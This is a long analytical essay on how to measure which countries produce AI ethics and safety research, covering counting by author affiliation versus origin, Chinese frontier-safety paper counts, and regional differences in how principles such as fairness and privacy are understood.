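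Scopus is poorly suited to finding alignment research because it leaves out most workshops and many computer science conferences. McKinlay and colleagues also acknowledge that people working on modern AI systems write a good deal on non-academic platforms, which their study didn't search. An earlier study, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), used similar indexes to search for topics such as robustness, explainability and value alignment. Few people who work on alignment would recognise their field in the results. The journals with the most papers on technical safety were general ones, such as *Expert Systems with Applications* and *Neurocomputing*, and common keywords included "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms".

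Juric and colleagues acknowledged that much of the interesting work appeared only as preprints or on blogs, sometimes in the comments, and that some of it didn't appear at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, one of the oldest alignment organisations, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its research.

### Forums, laboratories and training programmes

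No one seems to have counted forum posts on alignment by the writer's country, and such a count would be hard to make. Many people who write on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two websites where much alignment research first appears, use pseudonyms or name no institution, so the usual method of taking a country from an author's affiliation doesn't work. One could look up the most active writers by hand, but that would favour people who are already well known.

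Another approach is to choose a list of organisations and collect everything they publish. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends its collection of safety papers this way. Most of the organisations it adds by name are American or British, including Anthropic, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute, and none is Chinese. This is a sensible way to study what well-known safety groups write about, but using it to find out where safety research is written would be circular, because the choice of organisations largely determines the answer.

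The absence of company research from scholarly databases matters because that research is a large part of the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers by AI companies and by universities from January 2020 to March 2025, splitting credit for joint papers. Companies account for 255 of the 693 papers on safety and reliability, or 37%, compared with 29% of all papers on generative AI. The companies concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation. If a few companies in one country do much of the alignment work, a count dominated by universities will understate that country's share.

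Laboratories also publish safety results with their models, outside journals and conferences. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for such results in 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, as *The Indian Express* reported in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found results for 31 releases, only nine of which had them by launch day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but the study has no comparable percentage for American companies. A count of laboratory reports would very likely favour the United States, but it would partly measure willingness to disclose, since the Chinese companies may have run tests and kept the results private.

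The evidence on training programmes and research hubs is even thinner. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcaster's account of a 2026 visit, reports that speakers there counted roughly sixteen AI safety research hubs worldwide. The three they named were Constellation in Berkeley, LISA in London and SASH in Singapore. The figure comes from a remark at an event, with no published list to check it against. A proper count would also need a rule for cases such as a student from Brazil who spends three months in a London programme and then goes home.

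### Counting Chinese safety research directly

Better figures exist for China alone. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced general models. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous half year and identified 11 research groups that wrote a substantial portion of them. By mid-2026, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the database was gaining 50 to 60 papers a month, up from a couple a month in 2023.

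In early 2024, China was producing about 15 frontier safety papers a month, or about 180 a year. The estimate for 2024 from ETO's broader data is about 2,100 Chinese articles, so frontier safety was less than a tenth of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research. The same may well be true of the United States, but nobody has compiled a comparable American list. The Chinese figures can therefore be used to track growth, but not to calculate China's share of the world total.

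China's current rate of 50 to 60 frontier safety papers a month comes to between 600 and 720 a year. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences accepted about 1,300 narrowly defined safety papers from the whole world in 2025. The first figure can't be treated as a share of the second, because the years, definitions and kinds of publication differ, but the figures do suggest that China does a substantial amount of frontier safety research.

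Chinese safety work also appears in forms that a count of papers misses, because a scholarly database might well not include them. Concordia AI's review of 2024, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, refers to more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, some of them from government-backed institutes. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, also from Concordia AI, describes a later 90-page report by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, on the risks of autonomous AI agents.

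Counting organisations would give a very different picture from counting papers. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026) argues that China has few independent safety organisations mainly because nobody funds them, not because Chinese researchers don't care. Foreign nonprofits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under a system that public-security authorities oversee, and Chinese donors mostly give to health and education. The article estimates that Western philanthropists spend between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety. Graduates in San Francisco or London can make a career of AI safety, but China has only a few posts outside underfunded doctoral programmes.

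Most Chinese safety research comes from universities, companies and state-backed institutes that mainly do other things. About one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds its own language models. ChinaTalk reports that even China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes has no budget or staff of its own and is a network of people who already worked at places such as Tsinghua University. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the network to February 2025. A list of the world's dedicated alignment organisations would therefore include almost none in China, and would miss a research community that now publishes hundreds of papers a year.

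## Does an author's address show whose perspective a work carries?

An author's address determines which country a paper is counted under, but it doesn't show where the author grew up, whom they consulted or whom they were writing for. If many researchers at American universities come from other countries, the American share of papers may overstate how much of the field reflects an American point of view.

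### Where did researchers at American and European institutions study?

The best recent data are on AI research in general. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. It treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin.

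| | Took first degree there | Work there now | Share of its graduates who work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 34% | 89% |
| China | 57% | 41% | 69% |

Counting by first degree instead of workplace would cut the American share by more than half and raise the Chinese one by 16 points.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how many researchers at American institutions took their first degree in the United States. Of all the researchers, 13% took their first degree there, and 89% of those stayed, which is about 11.6% of the total. Since 34% of all the researchers work in the United States, only about a third of those working there took their first degree in the country. The same calculation for China gives about 96%. A Chinese address is therefore a much better guide than an American one to where a researcher took their first degree.

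American institutions probably now have more researchers with a Chinese first degree than with an American one. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the Chinese share at 38% for 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment reports a rise of four points by 2025. In 2019 Americans were still slightly ahead, by 31% to 27%, with Europe and India at 11% each, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

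Europe loses more AI researchers than it gains, so its share would be higher in a count by first degree. State of European Tech (2020) reports that 22% of leading AI researchers had studied in Europe but only 14% worked there. For the United States, the figures were 20% and 59%. Together, the two regions employed 73% of these researchers but had educated only 42%. These totals don't show how many people at European institutions came from outside Europe, because arrivals offset some of the departures.

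Authors' addresses may be becoming a better guide to their origin. MacroPolo (2020), the think tank project that began the NeurIPS series, found that 53% of top researchers worked outside the country of their first degree. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) put the figure at 42% for 2022. More Chinese graduates, in particular, now stay in China.

Sheehan and Zhuang acknowledge that a first degree is only a rough sign of origin. Someone who leaves Lagos at 18 for a university in Boston, for example, counts as American. The career histories are also self-reported, taken from the website that NeurIPS uses for submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

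The bigger problem is that NeurIPS authors mostly do technical work, while many people in AI ethics are lawyers, philosophers or doctors, who may move between countries less. In the health fairness papers that Alberto and colleagues studied, at least a fifth of the first authors working in the United States came from another country. The true share may be higher, but a fifth is far below two thirds.

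The difference matters a good deal for the bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected, 48.7% of which have a first author with an American address. If a fifth of those first authors came from abroad, the rest, who come from the United States, would account for about 39% of the papers. If two thirds came from abroad, the rest would account for about 16%. Both figures are hypothetical, since nobody has traced these authors' careers.

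### A British paper about Western dominance

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, argue that colonial-era patterns of power survive in how companies and governments build, test and regulate AI. One of their cases is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. It chose Nigeria and Kenya partly because their data protection laws were weaker. The paper also cites the guideline survey by Jobin and colleagues as evidence that richer countries have the power to set norms for AI.

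Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac wrote a paper that criticises Western dominance. Mohamed and Isaac give DeepMind in London as their address, and Png gives the University of Oxford, so whole, fractional and first-author counting all credit the paper entirely to Britain and add it to the Western total.

A rule about company ownership could change which country gets credit for a paper. State of European Tech assigned researchers to the country of their institution's headquarters, whereas MacroPolo used the researchers' own location to work out who had emigrated. If credit is split by author and DeepMind's staff count under its American parent, Google, two thirds of the credit for *Decolonial AI* goes to the United States.

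The authors' backgrounds are more varied than their addresses. Mohamed grew up in South Africa, according to TIME's *Shakir Mohamed*. He took his first degree in Johannesburg and his doctorate at Cambridge. The directory entry *Shakir Mohamed* from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, lists his country as the United Kingdom. Png was born in London to a St Lucian mother and a Chinese Singaporean father, according to International Curators Forum's *Marie-Therese Png*. A count by first degree would move Mohamed's third of the paper to South Africa but leave Png's in Britain, because she studied at Oxford. It would not reflect her family's ties to two former British colonies, which may or may not have influenced what she wrote about colonialism.

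The paper takes the concept of coloniality largely from Latin American thinkers such as the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, and it uses the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o's argument against English as the default language of teaching. Counting authors' addresses or birthplaces would not reveal these influences.

Someone who thinks employers matter more could also cite this paper. VentureBeat's *DeepMind researchers propose rebuilding the AI industry on a base of anticolonialism* mentions that Png had been an intern at DeepMind, so all three authors had worked there. In discussing exploitative testing, they name Cambridge Analytica and Palantir, but not Google. That could reflect caution about an employer, or just that these cases were well documented. They do describe technology corporations in general as centres of power, which presumably includes their own.

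### A Nepali study with an American address

*Whose fairness?*, the study of bias research by Shrestha and colleagues, has five authors. Three list only a research centre in Nepal. Sanju Tiwari lists two institutions in India, and Tek Raj Chhetri lists both the Nepali centre and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Counting rule | Nepal | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
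| Fractional, by author | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fractional, by organisation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fractional, by country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| First author | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the paper by author gives each of the five authors a fifth, with Chhetri's fifth divided equally between Nepal and the United States. Splitting it by organisation puts India first, because Tiwari's two institutions are half of the four listed. Benk and colleagues used the corresponding author's country in their review of research on trust. This paper has two corresponding authors, Shrestha and Chhetri, so that rule would need a tie-breaker.

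Splitting credit by author probably comes closest to showing where the work happened, but it doesn't show who decided what to study. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chhetri conceived the study, developed its central idea and supervised it, while Abhash Shrestha did most of the analysis and wrote the first draft. Chhetri has ties to both Nepal and Massachusetts, and the American share of the credit ranges from zero to one full paper, depending on the counting rule.

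The research question seems to owe something to Nepal, since Chhetri had already worked on the team's earlier study of language models there. But the team wrote in English and searched mainly English-language databases. Contribution statements would be a better source than addresses for finding out who chooses the field's questions. Crediting each study to whoever conceived it would split this one equally between Nepal and the United States.

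### Why affiliation might be the better indicator

Employers and funders decide which projects get money, supervisors teach students which problems are worth studying, and reviewers decide which papers to accept. Someone who leaves Beijing for a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then applies for American grants and jobs has strong reasons to work on problems that Americans consider important.

Many such people also stay for a long time. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 top researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors, who now train and assess other people. It would be odd to treat their work as expressing a Chinese perspective just because they went to university in China at 18.

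Shrestha and colleagues lean towards this side. They argue that the make-up of a research community, which they measure by address, affects which harms its members treat as central. They also suggest that heavy company participation could steer research towards the problems and data that matter to commercial platforms. This could happen whatever the nationality of the companies' researchers.

But if a work's perspective comes from the institution behind it, the country in the address can be the wrong thing to record. A paper from Google's laboratory in Accra counts as Ghanaian under the usual rules, although an American company pays for the work. In *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) found that the laboratory's director was from Senegal and had come from Facebook's AI group in California. The head of Microsoft's new laboratory in Nairobi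 had come from Microsoft's research arm in India, and before that from Xerox in France. Anyone who accepts the institutional argument should want to know the funder and the parent company as well as the city.

### Why background might matter anyway

People also notice problems because they have lived with them. TIME reports that Mohamed saw early in his career how few researchers came from Africa, and that in 2017 he co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba to strengthen AI research across the continent. He was working at DeepMind in London at the time, so his address alone would not explain that choice well.

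Knowledge of a place can change the technical work too. Chan and colleagues cite research on India, where several people often share one device, so a single record in a dataset may describe more than one person. Definitions of fairness from Western settings can then lose their meaning. A researcher who grew up in a household with one phone would be more likely to check for this. Others could learn about it by asking, but they would first have to suspect that a record might not match one person.

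Treating a country as one viewpoint also hides the people in it who have least in common with its government or universities. Mohamed and colleagues describe two cases in rich Western countries: a predictive system for child welfare in New Zealand that initially targeted Māori families, and Palantir's trial of predictive tools with the New Orleans police, which lacked public approval and disproportionately affected African Americans. A count by country would list both a Māori critic of the first system and an official who commissioned it as New Zealanders.

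Counts by address and counts by birthplace also fail to distinguish elites from other people in the same country. A person who gets from Johannesburg or Dhaka to a doctorate at Cambridge is unlikely to be typical of people at home, and a professor in Delhi may know little about the lives of people who label data for a few dollars a day. Mohamed and colleagues warn that dividing the world into "West and the rest" oversimplifies people's experience, and that writers should avoid speaking for the oppressed.

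Most of the evidence on both sides consists of plausible mechanisms and individual cases. A better test would be to follow researchers who move between countries and see whether their topics change. Their topics should drift towards those of their new colleagues if institutions matter more than background, and stay much the same if background matters more. Only ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's study left for China, which is too few for this test, and the sample didn't cover ethics, but much larger sets of career histories now exist.

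Until someone does that, affiliation seems a safer guide to the incentives an author faced than to what the author believes or knows, which it indicates only weakly. It is even harder to tell whose perspective a guideline document carries, because most name no authors and people from several countries may have drafted them.

### Would more authors from poorer countries change the questions?

Chan and colleagues argue that bringing more people from the Global South into AI will change little unless they also get the power to make decisions. Their clearest example is data labelling, in which workers mark up images or text so that a system can learn from them. Workers at Samasource, an American firm that hires in sub-Saharan Africa, earned about $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. Labellers often don't know what their work is for. The industry includes many people from poorer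 countries, but they have almost no say in what gets built.

Research laboratories offer better jobs, but Chan and colleagues see a similar problem there. They cite a count of 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, of which 68% were outside the United States. Yet 68% of the staff were inside it, and only four laboratories were in Africa. By these figures, the average laboratory abroad had less than a quarter as many staff as the average American one. (Chan and colleagues say half, which is roughly the ratio of the total staff numbers.)

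Chan and colleagues propose redistributing power as well as jobs. They say companies should bring local people into management and strategy, including decisions about which values AI systems should reflect. Governments could also build their own AI industries through education, investment and limits on foreign firms, much as South Korea once did with electronics. The paper points to Masakhane, a grassroots group working on African languages, whose members insist that they are researchers and not merely annotators and translators.

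The same argument applies to authorship. Suppose a team in Seattle designs a fairness study and then adds a collaborator in Kenya to collect the data. Under whole counting, Kenya would gain a paper and a chart of national output would show progress, even though the question, the definition of fairness and the budget had not changed.

Adding authors may still be useful. The evidence in Chan and colleagues is about labelling and company laboratories, and an author usually has far more influence over a paper than a labeller has over a product. Inclusion can also lead to power. Mohamed has served on the boards of three of the field's main conferences, including NeurIPS, according to the Royal Society's *Shakir Mohamed*. But he got there through Cambridge and DeepMind, so his career also supports the view that influence depends on joining the right institutions.

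Later work has taken up the argument without testing it directly. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) included a sympathetic summary. Muldoon and Wu (2023), both at British universities, argue more broadly that Western values and knowledge crowd out alternatives in the production of AI and limit the prospects for decolonising it. Shrestha and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues when they remark that people often acknowledge regional disparities but rarely measure them. Their own study measures authorship, which is the kind of inclusion that Chan and colleagues consider insufficient. A direct test would have to record who proposed each study, who paid for it and who could have turned it down.

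*The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* has four authors, who say their perspective is limited because they all worked and had studied at North American institutions. Three had addresses in the United States and one, Alan Chan, had an address in Montreal. Counting by first author still makes the paper Canadian, because the four contributed equally and listed themselves alphabetically, which put Chan first.

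## Do works from different regions raise different concerns?

Guidelines and papers from different regions raise surprisingly similar concerns at the level of broad principles. The differences are clearer in what people mean by those principles and in studies of particular places. People's surroundings may explain these differences by shaping how they frame the problems of AI. But governments, companies and campaigners also stress different things, as do lawyers and engineers, so some apparent regional differences may instead reflect the type of organization or profession behind the work.

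### The same five principles

Corrêa and colleagues recorded which of 17 principles each of their 200 guideline documents supports. In both North America and Europe, the top five are transparency, reliability, fairness, privacy and accountability. In Asia, beneficence (the principle that AI should do good and avoid harm) ranks fifth, supported by 74% of documents, and accountability ranks sixth, with 70%.

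This difference in ranking is probably due to one document, since the percentages are consistent with 17 of the 23 East Asian documents supporting beneficence and 16 supporting accountability. Even the American and British documents differ below fifth place, with freedom and autonomy sixth in the American ones (38%) and open source and fair competition sixth in the British ones (46%).

The percentages differ more than the rankings do. Only 34% of the American documents support beneficence, less than half the Asian share, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the Asian documents seem to name more principles. Six principles each appear in at least 70% of them, while the sixth most common American principle appears in 38%. An issuer that lists more principles is more likely to include beneficence, whether or not it matters more to that issuer.

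### Does the type of issuer matter more?

Governments most often mention transparency (89.5% of their documents), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil society groups fairness (88.2%). These figures can't show whether the type of issuer matters more than the continent, because Corrêa and colleagues give the top principle for each type of issuer but the top five for each continent. Two groups can share the same top five and still rank a different principle first, which could make the split between issuers look sharper than the one between continents.

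For reliability, one can at least compare companies with other issuers. It appears in 156 of the 200 documents (78%), including 42 of the 48 from companies (87.5%) and 114 of the 152 from other issuers (75%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the evidence that companies care more about reliability is suggestive at best.

Jobin and colleagues provide better evidence that the type of issuer matters, because they also looked at what the documents propose. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, which check how a system works. Technical solutions came mostly from companies. Companies also referred to discrimination much less often than to fairness or unwanted bias, while public bodies particularly emphasised jobs and democratic or social issues. A company and a regulator that both endorse fairness may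 therefore have different remedies in mind, such as a software adjustment for the company and an inspection for the regulator.

Type of issuer and region are hard to separate, because governments issue most of the policy documents from poorer countries, while companies and non-profits issue many of the American ones. If governments everywhere mention jobs more than other issuers do, jobs will seem to be a regional concern wherever most documents come from governments. A fair test would compare documents from the same type of issuer across regions. Readers can do this by combining filters in the online database that Corrêa and colleagues built, though outside the West the groups would soon become very small.

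### What the categories can hide

The finding that regions share principles also depends on the categories the researchers used. Corrêa and colleagues started with a list based on earlier surveys, whose documents were mostly Western. Their conditions for adding a principle included that it appeared more than ten times and didn't fit an existing category.

That threshold makes regional ideas hard to detect. The sample has 11 Chinese documents, so a principle unique to China would have to appear in every one of them to pass. A principle found only in Latin America, with seven documents, or Africa, with one, could never pass. The researchers knew that their sample leaned towards the West, which is partly why they didn't divide the principles into narrower ones. But the broad categories combine different ideas. One covers freedom, autonomy, democratic values and technological sovereignty, so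 a document calling for citizens to be free to refuse an automated decision counts the same as one calling for the country to build its own chips.

Surveys also categorize principles differently. Tidjon and Khomh report that the OECD's AI principles don't include responsibility, but one of the five is accountability, which Jobin and colleagues count as part of responsibility.

The same principle may mean different things in different documents. Corrêa and colleagues cite an example from the survey by Fjeld and colleagues. On their reading, China's 2018 white paper on AI standards allows for AI to gather more information about people than they agreed to share. India's discussion paper on a national AI strategy instead calls for greater public awareness, so that people can give meaningful consent. A survey would record both as supporting privacy.

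These differences don't always follow national stereotypes. Tencent's ARCC framework includes audits and people's right to know in its definition of transparency. Corrêa and colleagues compare this with a practical guide to responsible AI, which says people should be able to look inside a system but doesn't mention audits or a right to know.

Jobin and colleagues also found that documents disagreed about what their shared principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. For instance, to make AI transparent, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations or who was responsible for it. Most of the documents came from North America and Europe, so much of the disagreement must be among Western issuers, although the finding is sometimes taken as evidence of cultural differences.

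### Chinese and European principles

Closer comparisons of Chinese and European texts suggest some regional differences. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, argue that similar-sounding Chinese and EU principles can have different meanings and aims. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares frameworks from China, the EU, the United States and the IEEE and identifies transparency, accountability and fairness as common ground, but notes that in China transparency may have to give way to national security.

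The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) attributes part of the contrast to popular culture, where Chinese visions of the future show robots as companions and Western films such as *The Matrix* show them as rebels. But films are weak evidence of what the people who drafted the principles believed.

The most distinctive Chinese idea in these documents is harmony. The government's 2019 *Governance Principles* refer to harmony between humans and machines, which Nesta considers the main exception in a comparison that otherwise found more similarities than differences.

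In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Junhua Zhu (2022) writes that Zeng Yi, the lead author of the *Beijing AI Principles*, considers human-centred AI ethics short-sighted because it neglects the relationship between people and nature and would be poorly suited to AI systems if they ever became conscious or morally responsible. Zeng also thinks that both people and AI systems will have to change to live together.

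This is a difference in framing as well as values. A human-centred guideline sets out the standards that AI systems should meet, while Zeng also asks how people should adapt. In the scheme used by Corrêa and colleagues, the category closest to his view may be "human-centeredness", which is the approach he criticises.

Zeng proposed harmonious symbiosis as a core value for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Several experts and government representatives from Asia and Africa supported him, but others objected to the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind". The final text refers instead to peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It keeps part of the idea by saying that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment. A researcher who coded only the finished recommendation could easily miss the disagreement.

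Chinese AI ethics documents don't always include harmony, either. According to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, the 2018 white paper on standards recommended three ethical considerations much like those a European regulator could have listed: human interest, liability, and consistency between rights and responsibilities.

### What do Chinese researchers write about?

Research in Chinese is a better guide to Chinese concerns than a few official principles. Zhu read 262 articles on AI ethics, nearly all from 2019 and 2020, in leading Chinese social science journals. The table shows some of the issues the articles discussed, and an article could discuss several.

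| Issue | Articles | Share | What the authors often had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | 38% | Includes intrusion by AI surveillance |
| Equality | 95 | 36% | Online shops charging customers different prices, unequal access to AI, monopolies |
| Human agency | 88 | 34% | Whether AI could be a moral agent or surpass people |
| Security | 50 | 19% | Malfunctions, arms races and foreign propaganda |
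| Freedom | 49 | 19% | Narrowing of the information people see |
| Transparency | 37 | 14% | Systems whose workings nobody can explain |

Privacy ranks first among the concerns in the Chinese articles. This is at odds with a common belief that people in China worry less about privacy than people in the West do, which Frimpong (2024) also concluded in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* after reviewing English-language literature. Both findings could be true, since the articles reflect scholars' concerns rather than the public's. But a review limited to English is a poor basis for a claim about people in China, and the Chinese articles give a reason to doubt it.

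Equality also comes near the top, but the emphasis differs from that of American fairness research. The authors mostly discussed pricing, access to technology and the power of large companies. They mentioned sexism and racism as examples but rarely analysed them. Few used the word "freedom", even when they described people losing it, and they discussed surveillance as a privacy issue. A keyword search for "freedom" would therefore understate their concern about it.

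*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, compares 844 articles from Chinese institutions with 598 from EU institutions, all published between 2015 and 2024. Jiang used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to check each article for 13 issues. Privacy and human autonomy were prominent in both groups. Chinese authors wrote more about security and about AI escaping human control, while EU authors wrote more about transparency, fairness and inclusion. Over time, Chinese authors paid more attention to transparency, privacy and fairness, so the gap on some of these issues may be closing.

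Social science articles make up 84% of the Chinese sample but only 45% of the European one, so some differences between regions could be differences between disciplines. Jiang found similar patterns in both disciplines within each region, which makes the mix of disciplines less likely to explain the main results.

The correction for the model's mistakes is a bigger problem. Jiang compared the model's answers with hand labels for 78 articles and calculated how often the model was right about each issue in each group of articles. Jiang then multiplied each "yes", recorded as 1, by that accuracy and rounded the result. If the model was right 80% of the time, 1 becomes 0.8 and rounds back up to "yes", but if it was right 40% of the time, 1 becomes 0.4 and rounds down to "no". The procedure therefore either leaves an issue's count in a group unchanged or reduces it to zero. The broad contrasts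 agree with other evidence, such as the low rank of transparency in Zhu's count, but small differences between issues aren't reliable.

Jiang attributes the Chinese interest in security to Confucian respect for social stability. The thesis doesn't test this explanation, and government policy would explain the same pattern. Writers in different regions may share a concern because they face the same problem or because they have read the same documents. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* found that about two thirds of authors on the platform WeChat cited American or European sources.

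### What do experts elsewhere mean by the same words?

For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Bangladesh, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand and Nigeria, about five values that often appear in AI guidelines.

Many of the experts gave these values different meanings from those in the usual guidelines, though they didn't reject them. They described privacy as something families and communities share, whereas privacy laws typically protect individuals. Under such a law, one person can agree to share information that also exposes relatives. They saw transparency more as a basis for trust than as technical disclosure. One expert described farmers who became reluctant to share their data because nobody could explain how an AI tool predicted rain. On fairness, they emphasised access. A service can make equally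 accurate decisions about every group of users and still exclude anyone without electricity, a smartphone or a good connection.

These examples would lead to different designs. A developer who sees fairness as equal accuracy would test the model, while one who sees it as access might start by making the service work on a basic phone.

The interviews are much weaker evidence that such views vary by region. Oguine and colleagues asked participants to define each value "based on your cultural context", which invites answers about cultural difference. They interviewed only one participant each from the United States and France, too few for a comparison, and they say their findings don't represent whole cultures. The paper also seems to contain a labelling error, because it attributes its main quotation about collective privacy, which describes Māori families, to a participant from Bangladesh.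 Readers therefore can't safely match every view to a country.

### Whose data do fairness researchers use?

Septiandri and colleagues checked which people were studied in 416 papers from the FAccT conference between 2018 and 2022. They found 128 papers that used data about people from an identifiable country. In 84% of these, all the people were from Western countries, and in 63% they were all from the United States. Only nine papers studied exclusively non-Western people.

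Much of this comes from reusing the same datasets. Ninety of the 128 papers used only existing data. The most used were Adult, which contains American survey records on income (23 papers), COMPAS, which contains scores predicting whether American defendants would reoffend (21), and a set of 1,000 German credit records (13). Germany comes second in the number of papers largely because of those credit records. A researcher in any country can download them, so the data in a paper may be weak evidence of where its authors work or what they care about.

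Septiandri and colleagues also report that 94% of all participants were American, but they counted the people in a dataset again each time a paper reused it. The share of papers is therefore more informative.

At FAccT, there was no significant link between the number of countries a paper's authors came from and how WEIRD its study populations were. This doesn't settle whether origin matters, because the test ignored which countries they were, so a team from Paris and Berlin counted the same as one from Paris and Delhi. An earlier study of CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, found that 81% of papers had participants from the country where the authors worked. This suggests that location matters more when researchers recruit their own participants. The maps for FAccT show a similar pattern, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

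Lenders and Oloo looked at which places fairness papers discuss. In the titles and abstracts of 1,570 papers, they recorded 82 mentions of the United States, 60 of Europe as a whole, 12 of the UK, nine of China and seven of India. Of the 224 mentions of places in their table, 185 (83%) were of the Global North, as they define it.

The regional counts total 224, so at most one paper in seven named a place, and fewer did if some papers named more than one. The rest present their subject as general. Many of them probably use American data, given what Septiandri and colleagues found at FAccT, so a reader in Lagos may not learn from the abstract that a method has only been tried on Americans.

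First authors also came mostly from the Global North, although the Southern share rose from about 5% in the early years. Lenders and Oloo report authors' countries separately from the countries discussed, so their totals can't show whether Indian authors write about India more than British authors do. They have published their data, so anyone could make that comparison.

### Fairness in India

A detailed study of one country can reveal concerns that counts miss. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 people and analysed how organisations in India used AI. They argue that conventional fairness research is centred on the West in the groups it compares, the values it assumes and the methods it uses.

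A common fairness test compares how often a system makes mistakes about different groups. It works only if the records describe the right people, the groups are the ones that matter, and someone is able and willing to fix the problem.

Sambasivan and colleagues found that data in India is not always reliable, for social and economic reasons. An invented example shows how this can defeat the test. A lender uses phone records to assess 500 men and 500 women, all of whom would repay a loan. It wrongly rejects 10% of the men and 30% of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points. But 200 of the women use phones registered to male relatives, so the lender's records list them as men.

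| | Number of people | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual men | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Actual women | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Recorded as men | 700 | 110 | 16% |
| Recorded as women | 300 | 90 | 30% |

The gap now appears to be 14 points, although the lender treats women exactly as before. Women with no phone don't appear in the records. A better fairness formula wouldn't help, because the error is in the data.

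A fairness test can also fail by checking the wrong groups, since one built around race would miss discrimination by caste. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that replacing race with caste and keeping the rest of the method could make a system look fair without making it fairer. They found that the people who build AI systems in India are often far removed from the oppressed communities the systems affect, that developers seemed to apply double standards, and that people's high hopes for AI discouraged them from questioning it. A fairness test that depends on complaints will find little if few people expect the system to be wrong.

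Sambasivan and colleagues therefore also recommend changes outside the model, such as giving affected communities more power and building up the institutions that fair AI needs. This is a different account of the problem, in which a developer could pass every standard test and still solve little of it.

Their study can't show how common these failures are or whether they are specific to India. Poor data and distant developers cause problems in rich countries too, and interviews in one country can't measure how countries differ. Like *Decolonial AI*, the study counts as Western by its authors' addresses, since all five worked at Google Research and gave an address in Mountain View, California.

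### Different fields, different concerns

Researchers in the same country may also disagree about what matters because they work in different fields. In Lenders and Oloo's review, about 7% of computer scientists' papers focused on a specific group of people, such as women or disabled people, compared with about 21% of legal scholars' papers. Legal scholars were also more likely to write about a specific setting with its own laws, such as hiring or lending.

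Concerns differ more between AI ethics and AI safety than between regions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers mostly concern harms that people already experience, especially discrimination. The safety papers more often concern possible future failures, such as a system that behaves badly in unfamiliar conditions or pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Almost all the papers on workplace management by algorithm, or on people who can't challenge an automated decision, were ethics papers, while almost all those on AI agents that collude or improve themselves were safety papers.

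Some concerns appear in both fields, but often with a different emphasis.

| Shared concern | In ethics papers | In safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI decisions | Can the person affected understand the decision and act on it? | Can researchers understand and control what happens inside the model? |
| Testing | Are outcomes fair? | Is the system robust, and could someone misuse it? |
| Governance | Who is liable for harm? | Does the system stay reliable throughout its use? |
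| Changing conditions | Does a fair system stay fair? | Does an accurate system stay accurate? |

The differences between the two fields resemble the differences in meaning between regions, but region is unlikely to be the main cause here because American institutions are prominent in both fields. A rejected loan applicant's need for an explanation and an engineer's need to inspect a model are both prominent concerns in the United States.

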